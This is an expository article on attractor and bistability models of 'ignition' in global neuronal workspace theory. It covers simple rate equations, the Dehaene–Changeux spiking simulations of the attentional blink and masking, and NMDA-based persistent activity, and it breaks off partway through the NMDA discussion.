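# Attractor and bistability models of ignition in simulated neural networks

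## What ignition is and how a network can have two stable states

Ignition is a sudden, self-amplifying rise of activity across many areas of the cerebral cortex. It begins about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that a person reports noticing. When the same person misses the same stimulus, this rise is weak or absent. The term comes from global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues have developed since 1998. In that theory, ignition is the event by which a stimulus becomes conscious.

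Attractor models are the leading explanation for why the rise is so sudden. In these models, neurons that excite one another have two stable levels of activity, one low and one high. A strong enough input tips them from the low level to the high one, and their mutual excitation then keeps them there.

"Conscious" has a narrow meaning in this work. *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011) covers only conscious access, the step by which a content becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Whether access also explains what an experience feels like is a separate question. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues noted in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020) that researchers still disagree about how much the distinction matters.

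The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the original workspace theory in the 1980s. In his theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel on tasks such as processing faces or spatial orientation, and content becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Dehaene and Changeux located this workspace in excitatory neurons with long output fibres, which are especially dense in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Mashour and colleagues define ignition as the sudden, coherent activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while inhibition suppresses the rest of the workspace.

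A stimulus can fail to enter the workspace for two reasons. It may be too faint or too brief to notice, even for someone looking for it. Researchers call such a stimulus subliminal. Or it may be clearly visible but arrive while something else occupies the workspace. In the attentional blink, for example, a person who has just noticed one target often misses another that follows within a few hundred milliseconds. A model of ignition has to allow for both kinds of failure.

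### The findings that a model has to reproduce

The difference between early and late activity is clearest in recordings from inside the brain. In *The threshold for conscious report*, Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues trained monkeys to detect a faint circle shown for 50 milliseconds and, after a 450-millisecond delay, to look at where it had been. They recorded from V1, the first cortical area on the visual pathway, from V4, a later visual area, and from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. Higher-contrast circles evoked more activity in all three areas.

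The difference in activity between detected and missed circles was largest in the prefrontal cortex. For the easiest stimuli, activity on missed trials was 83 percent of that on detected trials in V4, but only 22 percent in the prefrontal cortex. V4 was also at least as active when the monkeys missed an easy circle as when they detected a difficult one, so visual activity alone cannot determine what they report. In the prefrontal cortex, detected circles evoked more activity than missed ones at every contrast, and after a detection the activity lasted until the eye movement.

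The data fit this pattern, in which early activity follows the stimulus and late activity follows the report, less neatly than textbook summaries suggest. V1 and V4 also fired more on detected trials, at every level of difficulty. For the most difficult circles, V4 activity on misses was only 14 percent of its activity on hits, so most of the signal had disappeared well before it could reach the frontal cortex. Van Vugt and colleagues presumed that the categorical behaviour of the prefrontal neurons was related to planning the eye movement.

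In people, the evidence comes mainly from masking, a method in which a second image follows the target and can make it invisible. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then surrounded its location with letters 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. Participants rated the digit's visibility on a continuous scale. The share of trials on which they saw it rose steeply as the interval increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of about 44. At intermediate intervals, the ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale, with few in between. Scalp recordings showed considerable processing of unseen digits in visual areas within the first 250 milliseconds. Activity across frontal, parietal and temporal areas after about 270 milliseconds correlated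 with participants' visibility reports.

Recordings from electrodes inside the human brain show a similar pattern. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) compared masked and visible words in ten patients and found that masked words evoked a wave of activity in several areas that faded quickly, mostly within 300 milliseconds. In their 2011 review, Dehaene and Changeux reported that visible words changed the late activity at 68.8 percent of the recording sites, compared with 24.4 percent for masked words.

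Researchers agree less about which late signal marks access, and so about exactly when and where ignition occurs. Dehaene and Changeux favoured the P3b, a broad positive wave on the scalp at roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds. Mashour and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier negative wave, which peaks at about 260 milliseconds, often distinguishes seen from unseen stimuli too, and that in some experiments only this earlier wave remains when participants report seeing a stimulus irrelevant to their task.

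The theory's requirements for a model have hardly changed over the years. *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (Dehaene, 2026), a lecture course at the Collège de France, lists the same predictions as the simulations of the early 2000s: activity on the way up the cortical hierarchy grows steadily with stimulus strength, and late activity is either high or low.

### One unit that excites itself

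A single equation is enough to show how smoothly varying input can have a two-valued result. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes that it emits per second. Input that raises the firing rate is excitation, and input that lowers it is inhibition. Take a population of excitatory neurons that also excite one another, and let r be its average firing rate on a scale from 0 (silent) to 1 (the maximum). A common way to write how r changes over time is

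τ dr/dt = −r + f(wr + I), with f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))).

The external input I is positive if it excites the population and negative if it inhibits it. The strength of the recurrent excitation, the drive that the population exerts on itself, is w. The function f is an S-shaped curve that converts the total input into the firing rate the population would settle at if that input stayed constant. The time constant τ sets how quickly the population approaches that rate, and is 20 milliseconds in the calculations below.

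A fixed point is a rate at which the population stays unless something disturbs it. At a fixed point, the two terms on the right of the equation cancel, so r = f(wr + I). With w = 1 and no outside input, the three fixed points are about 0.007, exactly 0.5, and about 0.993.

These three fixed points respond differently to a small disturbance. If the unit starts at 0.02, a little above the lowest fixed point, its drive on itself supports a rate of only 0.008, so activity sinks back towards 0.007. If it starts at 0.51, the drive supports a rate of 0.525, so activity and drive increase together until the rate reaches 0.993. From 0.49, the rate falls to 0.007 in the same way. The states at 0.007 and 0.993 are therefore stable, and each is an attractor, a state towards which nearby states move. The state at 0.5 is unstable and separates the two basins of attraction, with every rate below it leading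 to the low state and every rate above it to the high one. A system with two attractors under the same input is bistable.

Outside input, I, shifts the fixed points. As I increases from zero, the low state rises and the unstable state falls until they merge and vanish. This happens at the input where f, plotted against r, just touches the identity line, so its slope there is exactly 1. When w = 1, the slope is 10r(1 − r), which equals 1 at r = 0.113, where the low and unstable states merge, and at r = 0.887, where the high and unstable states merge. Substituting these rates into the fixed-point equation gives I = 0.181 and I = −0.181, respectively. The low state does not exist above I = 0.181, and the high state does not exist below I = −0.181. Such a change in the number or stability of the fixed points is called a bifurcation.

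The unit therefore shows hysteresis. If the input I increases very slowly from a strongly negative value, the unit stays nearly silent until I passes 0.181, where its rate jumps from about 0.11 to almost 1. If I then decreases, the rate jumps back down only at −0.181. Between these two values, the unit's activity depends on its history as well as its current input.

### A threshold for brief input

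Experiments on conscious access mostly use flashes rather than slow changes, so a pulse is the more relevant case. Suppose the unit is resting at 0.007 when an input of 0.3 switches on. Because this input is above 0.181, the low state vanishes for as long as the pulse lasts, and the rate starts to climb. When the pulse ends, the original three fixed points return. The rate then continues to the high state if it has passed 0.5, and falls back to the low state if it hasn't.

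Numerical integration of the equation gives a critical duration of 37 milliseconds. A 35-millisecond pulse raises the rate to 0.46, after which it decays to the low state. A 40-millisecond pulse raises it to 0.57, and it then keeps rising to 0.993 without further input. A stronger pulse of 0.5 needs only 16 milliseconds. A pulse of 0.2 needs about 168 milliseconds because it barely exceeds the value at which the low state disappears. Near r = 0.09 the upward drive almost cancels the decay, so the rate takes more than half of that time to rise from 0.05 to 0.15. A pulse weaker than 0.181 never switches the unit to the high state, however long it lasts.

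When a stimulus brings the unit close to this threshold, noise can determine which stable state it reaches. Near the unstable state, the distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 13 milliseconds, so two trials with rates of 0.49 and 0.51 at the end of the pulse soon diverge toward opposite states. If random fluctuations shift the rate a little from trial to trial, a pulse of 0.3 that lasts 37 milliseconds will leave the unit in the high state on some trials and the low state on others, and after a while almost never in between. Attractor models use this to explain how an identical stimulus can be seen on one trial and missed on the next.

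Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, found the same sequence of events in a somewhat richer circuit, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Before the stimulus, the circuit has a low attractor with excitation near 0, a high attractor near 0.5, and an unstable state near 0.2. The stimulus removes the low attractor and the unstable state, and both return when the stimulus ends. The trial is a hit if excitation has passed the unstable state by then, and a miss otherwise. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, found a duration threshold in a much larger simulated network of linked cortical areas too. Stimuli beyond a critical length set off activity that outlasted them for 200 to 300 milliseconds.

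Without input, the single unit stays in its high state, at 0.993, forever. Only inhibition can end that state, and by the symmetry of the equation, a pulse of −0.3 for 37 milliseconds is enough. Thoughts and percepts give way to others within moments, so a realistic model needs some process that ends or replaces the ignited state.

### A steep response without a second state

Reducing the recurrent strength to w = 0.3 changes the network's behavior in a way that is easy to overlook in data. The gain is the change in the settled firing rate per unit change in input. If s is the slope of f, the gain is s/(1 − ws), because each increase in rate feeds back and adds to the input that caused it. The greatest slope of f is 2.5, so the greatest gain is 2.5 with no recurrence and 2.5/(1 − 0.75) = 10 with w = 0.3.

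Such a unit has exactly one fixed point for each input, and that point is stable. Its steady firing rate therefore doesn't depend on past input, and the unit returns to rest when the input ends. On a plot of firing rate against input, it still seems to have a threshold near 0.35, because its rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the input increases by only 0.2, compared with 0.44 without recurrence.

Bistability becomes possible when the product of w and the greatest slope exceeds 1, which here means w above 0.4. With w = 0.5, an input of 0.25 gives the unit two stable states, at about 0.14 and 0.86, but they coexist only within a narrow range of inputs. The high state persists at zero input only if w is at least about 0.79.

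| Recurrent strength w | Settled response as input rises | Inputs with two stable states | High state survives without input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | smooth, greatest gain 2.5 | none | no |
| 0.3 | smooth, greatest gain 10 | none | no |
| 0.5 | jumps | 0.234 to 0.266 | no |
| 1 | jumps | −0.181 to 0.181 | yes |

These differences in recurrence also suggest how one brain can show both graded and two-valued activity. An area with weak recurrence follows its input and then goes quiet, as V1 roughly does, while an area or group of areas with strong recurrence can settle into a high state. Klatzmann and colleagues built a model of the monkey cortex that works along these lines, with transient activity in early visual areas and sustained activity in frontal and parietal areas. They tuned the model to make one prefrontal area bistable, so they assumed that area's two-valued activity rather than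 discovering it.

### Five meanings of "all-or-none"

Writers regularly describe ignition as all-or-none, a phrase that covers at least five distinct properties. These properties often occur together in a strongly recurrent network, but evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

*A steep response* to input strength is the weakest of them. A small increase in the stimulus, somewhere in the middle of its range, produces a large increase in activity or in the share of trials with a report. The visibility curve of Del Cul and colleagues is steep in this sense, but so is the response of the unit with w = 0.3. A steep response therefore does not prove bistability. Averaging over many trials makes bistability even harder to identify. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* that a smooth response and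 a mixture of high and low trials can produce the same average curve.

*Bimodal outcomes at threshold* occur when the same borderline stimulus is presented many times and the results of single trials fall into two clusters. Ratings of masked digits showed this pattern, and so does a bistable unit with noise. The pattern is stronger evidence of bistability than a steep curve, but a unit with only one stable state can also produce it. Suppose the input to the unit with w = 0.3 varies between trials, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because attention wanders. About 62 percent of trials then settle at rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 14 percent settle in the middle half of the range. These two clusters come from variable input and a steep curve, without bistability. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter needs some idea of how much the input to the supposed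 bistable stage varied.

The high state of the unit with w = 1 shows *persistence after the input ends*, which resembles the prefrontal activity that outlasted a circle shown for 50 milliseconds to van Vugt and colleagues' monkeys. Bistability does not guarantee persistence, because the unit with w = 0.5 jumps between two levels while the right input is present but falls silent once that input is gone. Persistence also doesn't require two levels. A network that adds up its input and holds the total would keep a lasting trace that was stronger for stronger stimuli.

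*Hysteresis* is the most specific of the five signs of bistability, provided that the input changes slowly enough for the unit to settle at each step. A sluggish system with only one stable state also lags behind fast changes in input, which leaves a similar gap between the upward and downward curves. If the input changes more slowly, that gap shrinks towards zero, whereas in the unit with w = 1 it stays close to 0.36, the distance between −0.181 and 0.181. Strong noise would shrink the gap in this unit too, because fluctuations would carry it to the other state early. Experiments with brief flashes at random strengths, like the ones above, cannot show hysteresis because each trial starts from rest.

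*Exclusion of competing contents* is a relation between possible ignitions, so modeling it takes at least two units. Suppose two units, each with w = 1, inhibit each other through connections of strength 0.5. Without outside input, the pair can rest with both units low, or with either one high and the other low. Both cannot be above 0.5, because each rate would have to exceed 0.5 plus half of the other. Their sum would then have to exceed 2, but neither rate can exceed 1. If one unit is already high, a pulse of 0.3 to the other fails at any duration, although 37 milliseconds would be enough if both units were low. This is a crude version of the attentional blink, which Dehaene and Changeux, in the 2011 review, explain by inhibition within the workspace during an ignition. Exclusion does not require attractors, however, since a procedure that compares several numbers and passes on only the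 largest also excludes the others, and can do so in one step without feedback or any persistent state.

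## The first workspace simulations

Dehaene, Changeux and their colleagues published three computer models of the workspace, in 1998, 2003 and 2005. Together, these models make the strongest case that ignition works like a switch. On this account, every stimulus sends a wave of activity up the visual hierarchy. If the wave is still strong when it reaches the higher areas, they excite the lower areas that drove them, and this loop sustains itself after the stimulus has gone. The same loop would explain the threshold of perception, the attentional blink, and why a borderline stimulus is sometimes seen and sometimes missed.

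### From cell assemblies to mental effort

Dehaene and Changeux took the word "ignition" from the literature on cell assemblies, which the psychologist Donald Hebb introduced in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). A cell assembly is a group of neurons that have strengthened their mutual connections by repeatedly firing together. When enough of them fire, for instance when a person hears the word "dog", they set off the others. According to *A Review of Cell Assemblies*, this cascade can continue for seconds without further input, and its psychological counterpart is short-term memory.

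Milner (1957) argued that a network with only the properties Hebb had assumed would not behave like a cell assembly, and that a working version would have to draw on more recent physiology and some purely hypothetical processes. One difficulty is that, with excitation alone, nothing stops activity from spreading beyond one assembly. The workspace models use inhibition to contain it.

The first of these models, from *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998), simulated mental effort in the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The network had four units each for words, ink colors and spoken names, with direct connections that were stronger for reading than for color naming. A separate group of workspace units excited one another and had random, patchy connections to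 and from the rest. The units had graded activity levels between 0 and 1 rather than spikes.

Workspace units influenced the others by multiplication. If A is the sum of a unit's ordinary inputs and D is the input descending from the workspace, the unit's activity is

S = sigmoid(A × F(D)).

The function F equals 1 when D is zero, approaches 2 when D is strongly positive, and approaches 0 when D is strongly negative. The workspace can therefore nearly double the effect of a unit's ordinary input or almost cancel it.

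The direct connections were enough for reading words or naming a color with no conflicting word, and the workspace became inactive. When the task changed to naming the ink color despite a conflicting word, the network kept reading the word, and its errors raised a vigilance signal that activated the workspace. The workspace's activity varied from trial to trial for about 30 trials, then settled into a pattern that amplified the color units and suppressed the word units. With practice, the direct connections adjusted, and the workspace became inactive again.

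Once active, a workspace pattern could outlast its input, so the network could also delay its response until the stimulus had gone. The model was therefore an early example of self-sustaining workspace activity. It did not test whether access is all-or-none, because Dehaene and colleagues assumed that a single representation invades the workspace in an all-or-none way and did not vary the strength of the stimulus.

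### The spiking network of 2003

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003), in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception*, moved from modelling effort to modelling perception by simulating the attentional blink. They replaced the graded units with spiking model neurons. The numbers below come from Dehaene and Changeux (2005), who used the same general architecture and described it in more detail.

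Each neuron has a voltage V across its membrane, which changes according to

C dV/dt = −g(V − V_rest) − I_synapses − I_oscillation − I_adaptation − I_stimulus − I_vigilance.

The first term pulls the voltage back towards a resting value of −67 millivolts, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Because of the minus signs, a negative current excites the neuron and a positive one inhibits it. When the voltage reaches −48 millivolts, the neuron spikes, its voltage drops to −80 millivolts, and it does not fire again for 4 milliseconds. The oscillation term combines a sodium and a potassium current that can make the voltage swing up and down 30 to 45 times a second without any stimulus. Only the excitatory neurons of the cortex have the adaptation current, which grows with every spike and makes the next one less likely. The vigilance current represents the arousing influence of the brainstem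 and other deep structures.

The network has 960 neurons, grouped into columns of 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory cells. Each column spans three cortical layers and a matching part of the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. Four areas, A to D, form a hierarchy, and each area has two columns, one for each possible stimulus.

A stimulus enters through the thalamic neurons of one column in area A. Excitation then moves up one area at a time through AMPA receptors, which respond quickly to the transmitter glutamate. Each area also sends excitation back to every area below it through NMDA receptors. These also respond to glutamate, but their current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the feedback from one spike is still present when later spikes arrive. The feedback is strongest between columns that code for the same stimulus.

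Inhibitory neurons act only within their own area, and each of their connections to the rival column is five times as strong as each connection to their own. In the 2003 model, Dehaene and colleagues left out inhibition between the two targets in the early areas, A and B. Two stimuli could therefore pass through these areas side by side, and they competed only in C and D.

### Why one target blocks another

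In the simulated attentional blink, the first target activates its columns in all four areas, and feedback keeps them firing. Their inhibitory neurons suppress the second target's columns in areas C and D. When the second target appears, its activity spreads through A and B as usual but cannot build up in C and D, so it gets no feedback from them and dies out.

The delay between the targets matters because ignition takes time to start and then ends by itself. If the second target follows almost at once, the first is not yet inhibiting it, so the second can still compete. If the second target arrives during the 200 to 300 milliseconds of the first ignition, it fails to ignite. Later, the inhibition is gone and the second target can ignite.

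The timing fits human data only loosely. According to *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, a review of brain rhythms in the attentional blink, the blink is greatest when the second target follows the first by about 300 milliseconds. With the 2005 settings, the first ignition would be ending at about that time. If adaptation built up more slowly, the ignition would last longer and the fit would improve, but Dehaene and Changeux say that its duration depends on their choice of parameters.

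People often report both targets when the second directly follows the first. This finding, known as lag-1 sparing, poses a different problem. If only one assembly can be active at a time, the two targets must either enter the workspace as one combined content or ignite one after the other. If they ignite one after the other, some trace of the later target must survive until the workspace is free.

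The model did better with a prediction about single trials. Near the critical delays, the second target either ignites fully or doesn't ignite at all, so people should see it clearly or miss it completely, with few experiences in between. Sergent (2005), in *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience*, combined the model with behavioral experiments in which participants rated the visibility of the second target on a continuous scale. During the blink, their ratings were all-or-none. Average visibility falls during the blink because people miss the target on more trials, and the targets they do see don't look much fainter.

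These ratings are evidence against a simple gradual weakening of perception but, like the clustered ratings of masked digits, they don't establish bistability. The model also requires the early response to a missed target to survive. Dehaene and Changeux cite independent evidence for this from a brain-imaging study by Marois, Yi and Chun, in which pictures of houses that people missed during the blink still activated a visual area specialized for places. The missed pictures did not produce the joint activity of parietal, frontal and cingulate areas that accompanied seen pictures.

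### How long a stimulus has to last

In the attentional blink, competition can prevent a strong stimulus from triggering ignition. In 2005, Dehaene and Changeux examined very brief stimuli that had no competitors.

When stimulated in isolation, a single column fired for as long as the stimulus lasted and then quickly returned to its background rate. In the complete network, a very short stimulus caused a correspondingly short wave that travelled up the hierarchy and faded, mostly within areas A and B. When the stimulus lasted longer than a critical duration, areas B, C and D became active enough to re-excite the areas below them, and all four areas continued to fire after the stimulus had ended.

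In area A, the two stages appeared as two peaks of firing. The stimulus caused the first peak, whose length varied with the stimulus duration. Feedback caused the second, whose length was independent of the stimulus duration. When Dehaene and Changeux removed the top-down connections, only the first peak remained. Making these connections weaker or sparser raised the critical duration, and beyond some point no stimulus could cause ignition.

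The critical duration also depended on vigilance. With a vigilance current of −1.0 microamperes per square centimeter, a 5-millisecond stimulus could be enough for ignition. At −0.8, where neurons received less excitation, the threshold was 15 milliseconds, and at −0.6 it was more than 30. At that level, the network could still ignite but had no spontaneous spikes or oscillations. Dehaene and Changeux tentatively compared this to the minimally conscious state, in which patients show fluctuating signs of perception. With still less vigilance, even long and intense stimuli never got past the first stages of processing.

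As the vigilance current increased, spontaneous oscillations appeared at a definite threshold and their amplitude grew smoothly from zero, a transition called a Hopf bifurcation. Ignition, by contrast, was a jump to a much higher level of firing. Dehaene and Changeux used this difference to distinguish being awake, which can vary by degrees, from gaining access to a particular content, which is all-or-none in their model.

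The threshold was studied more closely by giving the network the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, with the vigilance current fixed at −0.9. On most trials the first wave reached area D, at the top of the hierarchy, so some activity there was not enough for ignition. Firing rates between 75 and 225 milliseconds after the stimulus fell into two clusters. Activity on trials with and without ignition was almost identical at first, then diverged sharply at about 110 milliseconds.

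This version of the network had no randomness once a simulation began, so the outcome depended entirely on the network's state when the stimulus arrived. Dehaene and Changeux tried to predict ignition from the average firing rate, the average voltage, and the amplitude and phase of the oscillations just before the stimulus. Only phase predicted ignition reliably. Ignition was more likely when the stimulus reached neurons already close to firing. The statistical evidence for this was modest (p < 0.045). If the four measures were independent and none predicted ignition, at least one would still reach that level about 17 percent of the time. The stronger result is that the trials formed two clusters even though every trial had the same stimulus and vigilance setting.

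### Why the ignited state ends

In the model, adaptation ends the ignited state. Each spike adds 0.01 millisiemens per square centimeter to a conductance that pulls the neuron's voltage down towards −70 millivolts, and each addition decays with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. At 75 spikes a second, a rate within the model's range during spontaneous ignition, this conductance reaches about 0.10 millisiemens per square centimeter after 230 milliseconds, which matches the leak conductance that returns the neuron's voltage to rest. Recurrent excitation eventually cannot overcome the combined pull, and the assembly stops firing.

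When Dehaene and Changeux switched adaptation off, activity continued practically indefinitely. This is the clearest evidence that their network has a second stable state. With adaptation on, this state is metastable, meaning it lasts for a while and then ends without any outside cause. The stimulus pushes the network into this state's basin of attraction, and the slow increase in adaptation then removes that basin.

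With the vigilance current at −0.9, the metastable state had a fixed length, so any stimulus long enough to cause ignition but shorter than 230 milliseconds produced about 230 milliseconds of firing. Longer stimuli produced firing that lasted as long as they did. Dehaene and Changeux compared this curve of firing duration against stimulus duration with results from an experiment by Robert Efron, whose observers judged when brief visual stimuli began and ended. The observers perceived all stimuli below a critical duration as lasting about 130 milliseconds, and judged longer ones fairly accurately. Both curves are flat at first and then rise, but the simulated plateau is almost twice as long. Dehaene and Changeux claimed only a qualitative match and left open whether visual persistence comes from global loops or from something more local, possibly within the visual system.

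### Backward masking in the same circuit

Masking combines the two ways a stimulus can fail in these models, because the target is brief and a competitor follows it. The 2005 simulations varied the duration of the stimulus and did not include a mask, but the circuit suggests how one would work.

Suppose the target and the mask drive rival columns. Both signals climb the hierarchy at about the same speed, so the mask reaches area C after the target, with roughly the same delay as on the screen. During this delay, the target's columns can build up feedback without interference. If the delay is long enough, the target has already ignited when the mask arrives and can inhibit the mask's columns. If it is too short, the mask's columns inhibit the target's before the feedback loop can support itself. By then, the target's first wave has already passed through the early areas, which would explain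 why a masked word or digit can still influence behavior.

Signals take time to travel around the loop. In the 2005 network, the shortest route from the upper layer of area A to area D and back involves 29 milliseconds of transmission delays, and the neurons need further time to reach their firing threshold. Shorter loops, such as the one between A and B, take 13 milliseconds. Ignition requires several of these loops to reinforce one another, so a masking threshold of tens of milliseconds is plausible. Del Cul and colleagues similarly interpreted the human threshold of about 50 milliseconds as the time that recurrent loops need to establish sustained activity. The agreement is only rough, because changing vigilance alone shifts the model's threshold between 5 and over 30 milliseconds.

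Dehaene and Changeux found support in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where an early peak of firing occurred whether or not the animals reported the stimulus, but a later, sustained response occurred only when they did. Van Vugt and colleagues later found that detected circles evoked more activity than missed ones even in V1. This complicates the picture because it suggests that some of the difference arises before any global loop has closed.

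*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two ways a stimulus can fail to gain conscious access, and the models also supply a mechanism for each. In the network, a subliminal stimulus fails because its upward wave is too weak. A preconscious stimulus, which is strong enough but unattended, fails because a rival inhibits it, and it could still gain access if the workspace became free in time.

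### Spontaneous ignition and inattentional blindness

The 2005 network could also ignite without a stimulus. Spontaneous ignition almost always began in area D and spread downward, the reverse of the order after an outside stimulus. It was rare at a vigilance current of −1.0. Beyond −1.2, ignitions followed one another continuously, and in a network with more than two assemblies, the assemblies ignited in random order. Dehaene and Changeux compared this to William James's stream of thought.

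They then tested how spontaneous ignition affects perception. They took a simulation in which one assembly ignited spontaneously, restarted it from exactly the same state, and added a stimulus for the other assembly at different times. A stimulus just before the spontaneous ignition prevented it. A stimulus during the ignition caused a short wave of activity that passed through areas A and B, sometimes reached C and D, and then disappeared. After the ignition ended, the same stimulus ignited its assembly normally.

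In the model, vigilance therefore makes neurons more responsive to weak stimuli, but at high levels it also fills the workspace with internally generated states that keep stimuli out. Stimuli should enter the workspace most easily at some intermediate level of vigilance.

Dehaene and Changeux proposed this blocking as an explanation of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a demanding task fail to notice something obvious. The simulation fits cases where a brief stimulus coincides with a thought, but it fits less well when the unnoticed object stays in view for several seconds, because a single ignition lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. Task-related contents would have to win the competition repeatedly to keep the object from being noticed. The 2005 model has no mechanism for this. Its spontaneous states follow one another at random, and Dehaene and Changeux acknowledged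 leaving out the reward-based systems that would select relevant contents.

### Broadcast patterns and a router

Two later spiking models kept the limited central workspace but expanded its role. *A spiking neuron model of cortical broadcast and competition* (Shanahan, 2008) builds the workspace from several interconnected regions that pass a pattern of activity among themselves. In the 2003 and 2005 networks, each content is a fixed set of columns that is either active or not. Shanahan's workspace sustains and distributes a spatial pattern while staying open to new patterns from outlying populations of neurons, which compete for influence over it. The model therefore comes closer to showing broadcasting, and one content replaces another as part of its normal operation.

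In the earlier perceptual models, nothing happens to a stimulus after it ignites. *The Brain's Router*, by Ariel Zylberberg, Diego Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), simulates a network that must also respond to the stimulus. A central group of neurons, the router, connects sensory neurons to motor neurons according to the current task. Sensory processing runs in parallel, but the router handles one task at a time, so a memory buffer holds the second stimulus while the router is busy.

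The buffer lets the router model explain why people respond late to some stimuli as well as why they miss others. When people have to respond to two clearly visible stimuli in rapid succession, they usually perceive both but respond late to the second, an effect called the psychological refractory period. The model reproduced the averages and distributions of response times in such dual tasks. If something erased the second stimulus from the buffer before the router was free, people would miss it, as in the attentional blink. The router is slow partly because it integrates sensory evidence over time, so the model has as much in common with theories of decision-making as with the original idea of a switch.

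### Which results depend on tuning

The duration threshold is the result that most clearly depends on the architecture. It disappeared when Dehaene and Changeux removed the top-down connections, and it was absent in an isolated column. It remained, with much the same results, whether spontaneous activity came from neurons oscillating by themselves or from random noise. Many of the constants for single neurons and synapses came unchanged from earlier models by other researchers, which limits how far the 2005 model could have been adjusted to fit the data.

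Whether ignition is global depends more on tuning. Dehaene and Changeux explained that the loops inside a single column were too weak, "with the present parameters", to sustain activity. With stronger local connections, one area could ignite without the others. This matters for the dispute with Victor Lamme, who argues that recurrent activity within the visual system may be enough for a form of awareness that a person cannot report. The simulations show that long-range loops can produce ignition, but they can't show that the brain's local loops are too weak to produce it, because the modelers chose the strength of the local loops.

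Exclusion also follows directly from a design choice, the strong inhibition between rival columns. Early processing of a blocked target stays intact in the 2003 simulation because areas A and B lack such inhibition. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting behavior is not independent evidence for the theory. The experiment without adaptation showed that the duration of ignition comes from the adaptation current.

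The four-area network of 2005 cannot test some features of the theory. Every area, including the lowest, takes part in ignition, so the model cannot explain why some cortical areas sustain activity and others don't. Models with the measured connections of the macaque cortex address that question. The 2005 network also has no separate systems for memory, speech or evaluation to receive the broadcast. Dehaene and Changeux expected ignition to spread to further areas in a more complete model, but they did not simulate this. Because each stimulus has a single predefined column in each area, the network cannot form a new content or combine two existing ones.

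Dehaene and Changeux described ignition as a first-order transition, a term from physics for a discontinuous change such as water boiling. Their evidence was the threshold, the two clusters and the persistence of activity without adaptation. Slowly raising and lowering a constant input to look for hysteresis would have tested the claim more directly, but they did not do this.

They suggested an experiment on real brains in which cooling or inactivating the frontal, parietal and cingulate areas should abolish the late peak of firing in the visual cortex and leave the early peak intact. But they added that the brain has many top-down loops, and blocking only some of them might raise the threshold for ignition without preventing ignition. A partial effect would therefore fit the theory, but also many other accounts in which feedback merely strengthens perception. The experiment would be more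 informative if it also examined single trials near the new threshold, where the late response should still be either nearly absent or close to full strength.

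## Recurrent excitation, slow NMDA receptors and inhibition

The workspace simulations ignite through loops between areas, and their designers chose the strength of each loop. Whether a single patch of cortex could have two stable states depends on its cells and synapses, which modelers have studied mostly to explain working memory. After a cue disappears, some neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex keep firing at 10 to 50 spikes per second while the monkey remembers where the cue appeared. To reproduce this, a simulated circuit needs a quiet state and an active one under the same input, as a model of ignition does. Giving a circuit two states is easy, but making the active one settle and stay at 10 to 50 spikes per second is much harder.

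### Loop gain and the problem of high rates

When a population's firing rate rises by one spike per second, its neurons excite one another more, and the loop gain is the number of extra spikes per second that this added excitation can support. In the single-unit equation, the loop gain is w times the slope of f. It has to exceed 1 at some intermediate rate for two stable states to exist, and it has to be below 1 at the stable states themselves so that small disturbances die out. The gain is low in the quiet state because most neurons are too far below threshold to respond. At higher rates, some mechanism has to reduce the gain again, and that mechanism determines the population's firing rate in the active state.

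Wang (1999), in *Synaptic Basis of Cortical Persistent Activity*, compared fast and slow synapses in simulated networks. The networks typically had 1,000 excitatory neurons, and some versions added 200 inhibitory ones. AMPA receptors, the fast type, do not saturate until about 500 spikes per second. With these receptors alone, neurons in the active state fired at more than 110 spikes per second in one example. Weaker connections lowered the rate but also narrowed the range of background input over which the resting and active states both existed. Whenever that range was reasonably wide, neurons in the active state fired at 100 to 200 spikes per second or more.

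### What NMDA receptors change

In Wang's network, the time constant for the decay of current is 2 milliseconds at AMPA receptors and 80 milliseconds at NMDA receptors. Many later models use 100 milliseconds for NMDA. Wang illustrated the difference with a single neuron that excites itself and fires 36 times a second, or once every 28 milliseconds. When the neuron fires, about 70 percent of the NMDA current from its previous spike remains, but less than a millionth of the AMPA current. The NMDA current can therefore keep the neuron excited until it fires again.

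Because the slow current adds up, it also saturates. A synapse has a limited number of receptors, and once most are open, further spikes can open only a few more. If s is the average fraction of open NMDA channels and R is the firing rate of the sending neuron in spikes per second, Wang's approximation is

s = R/(R + 6.25).

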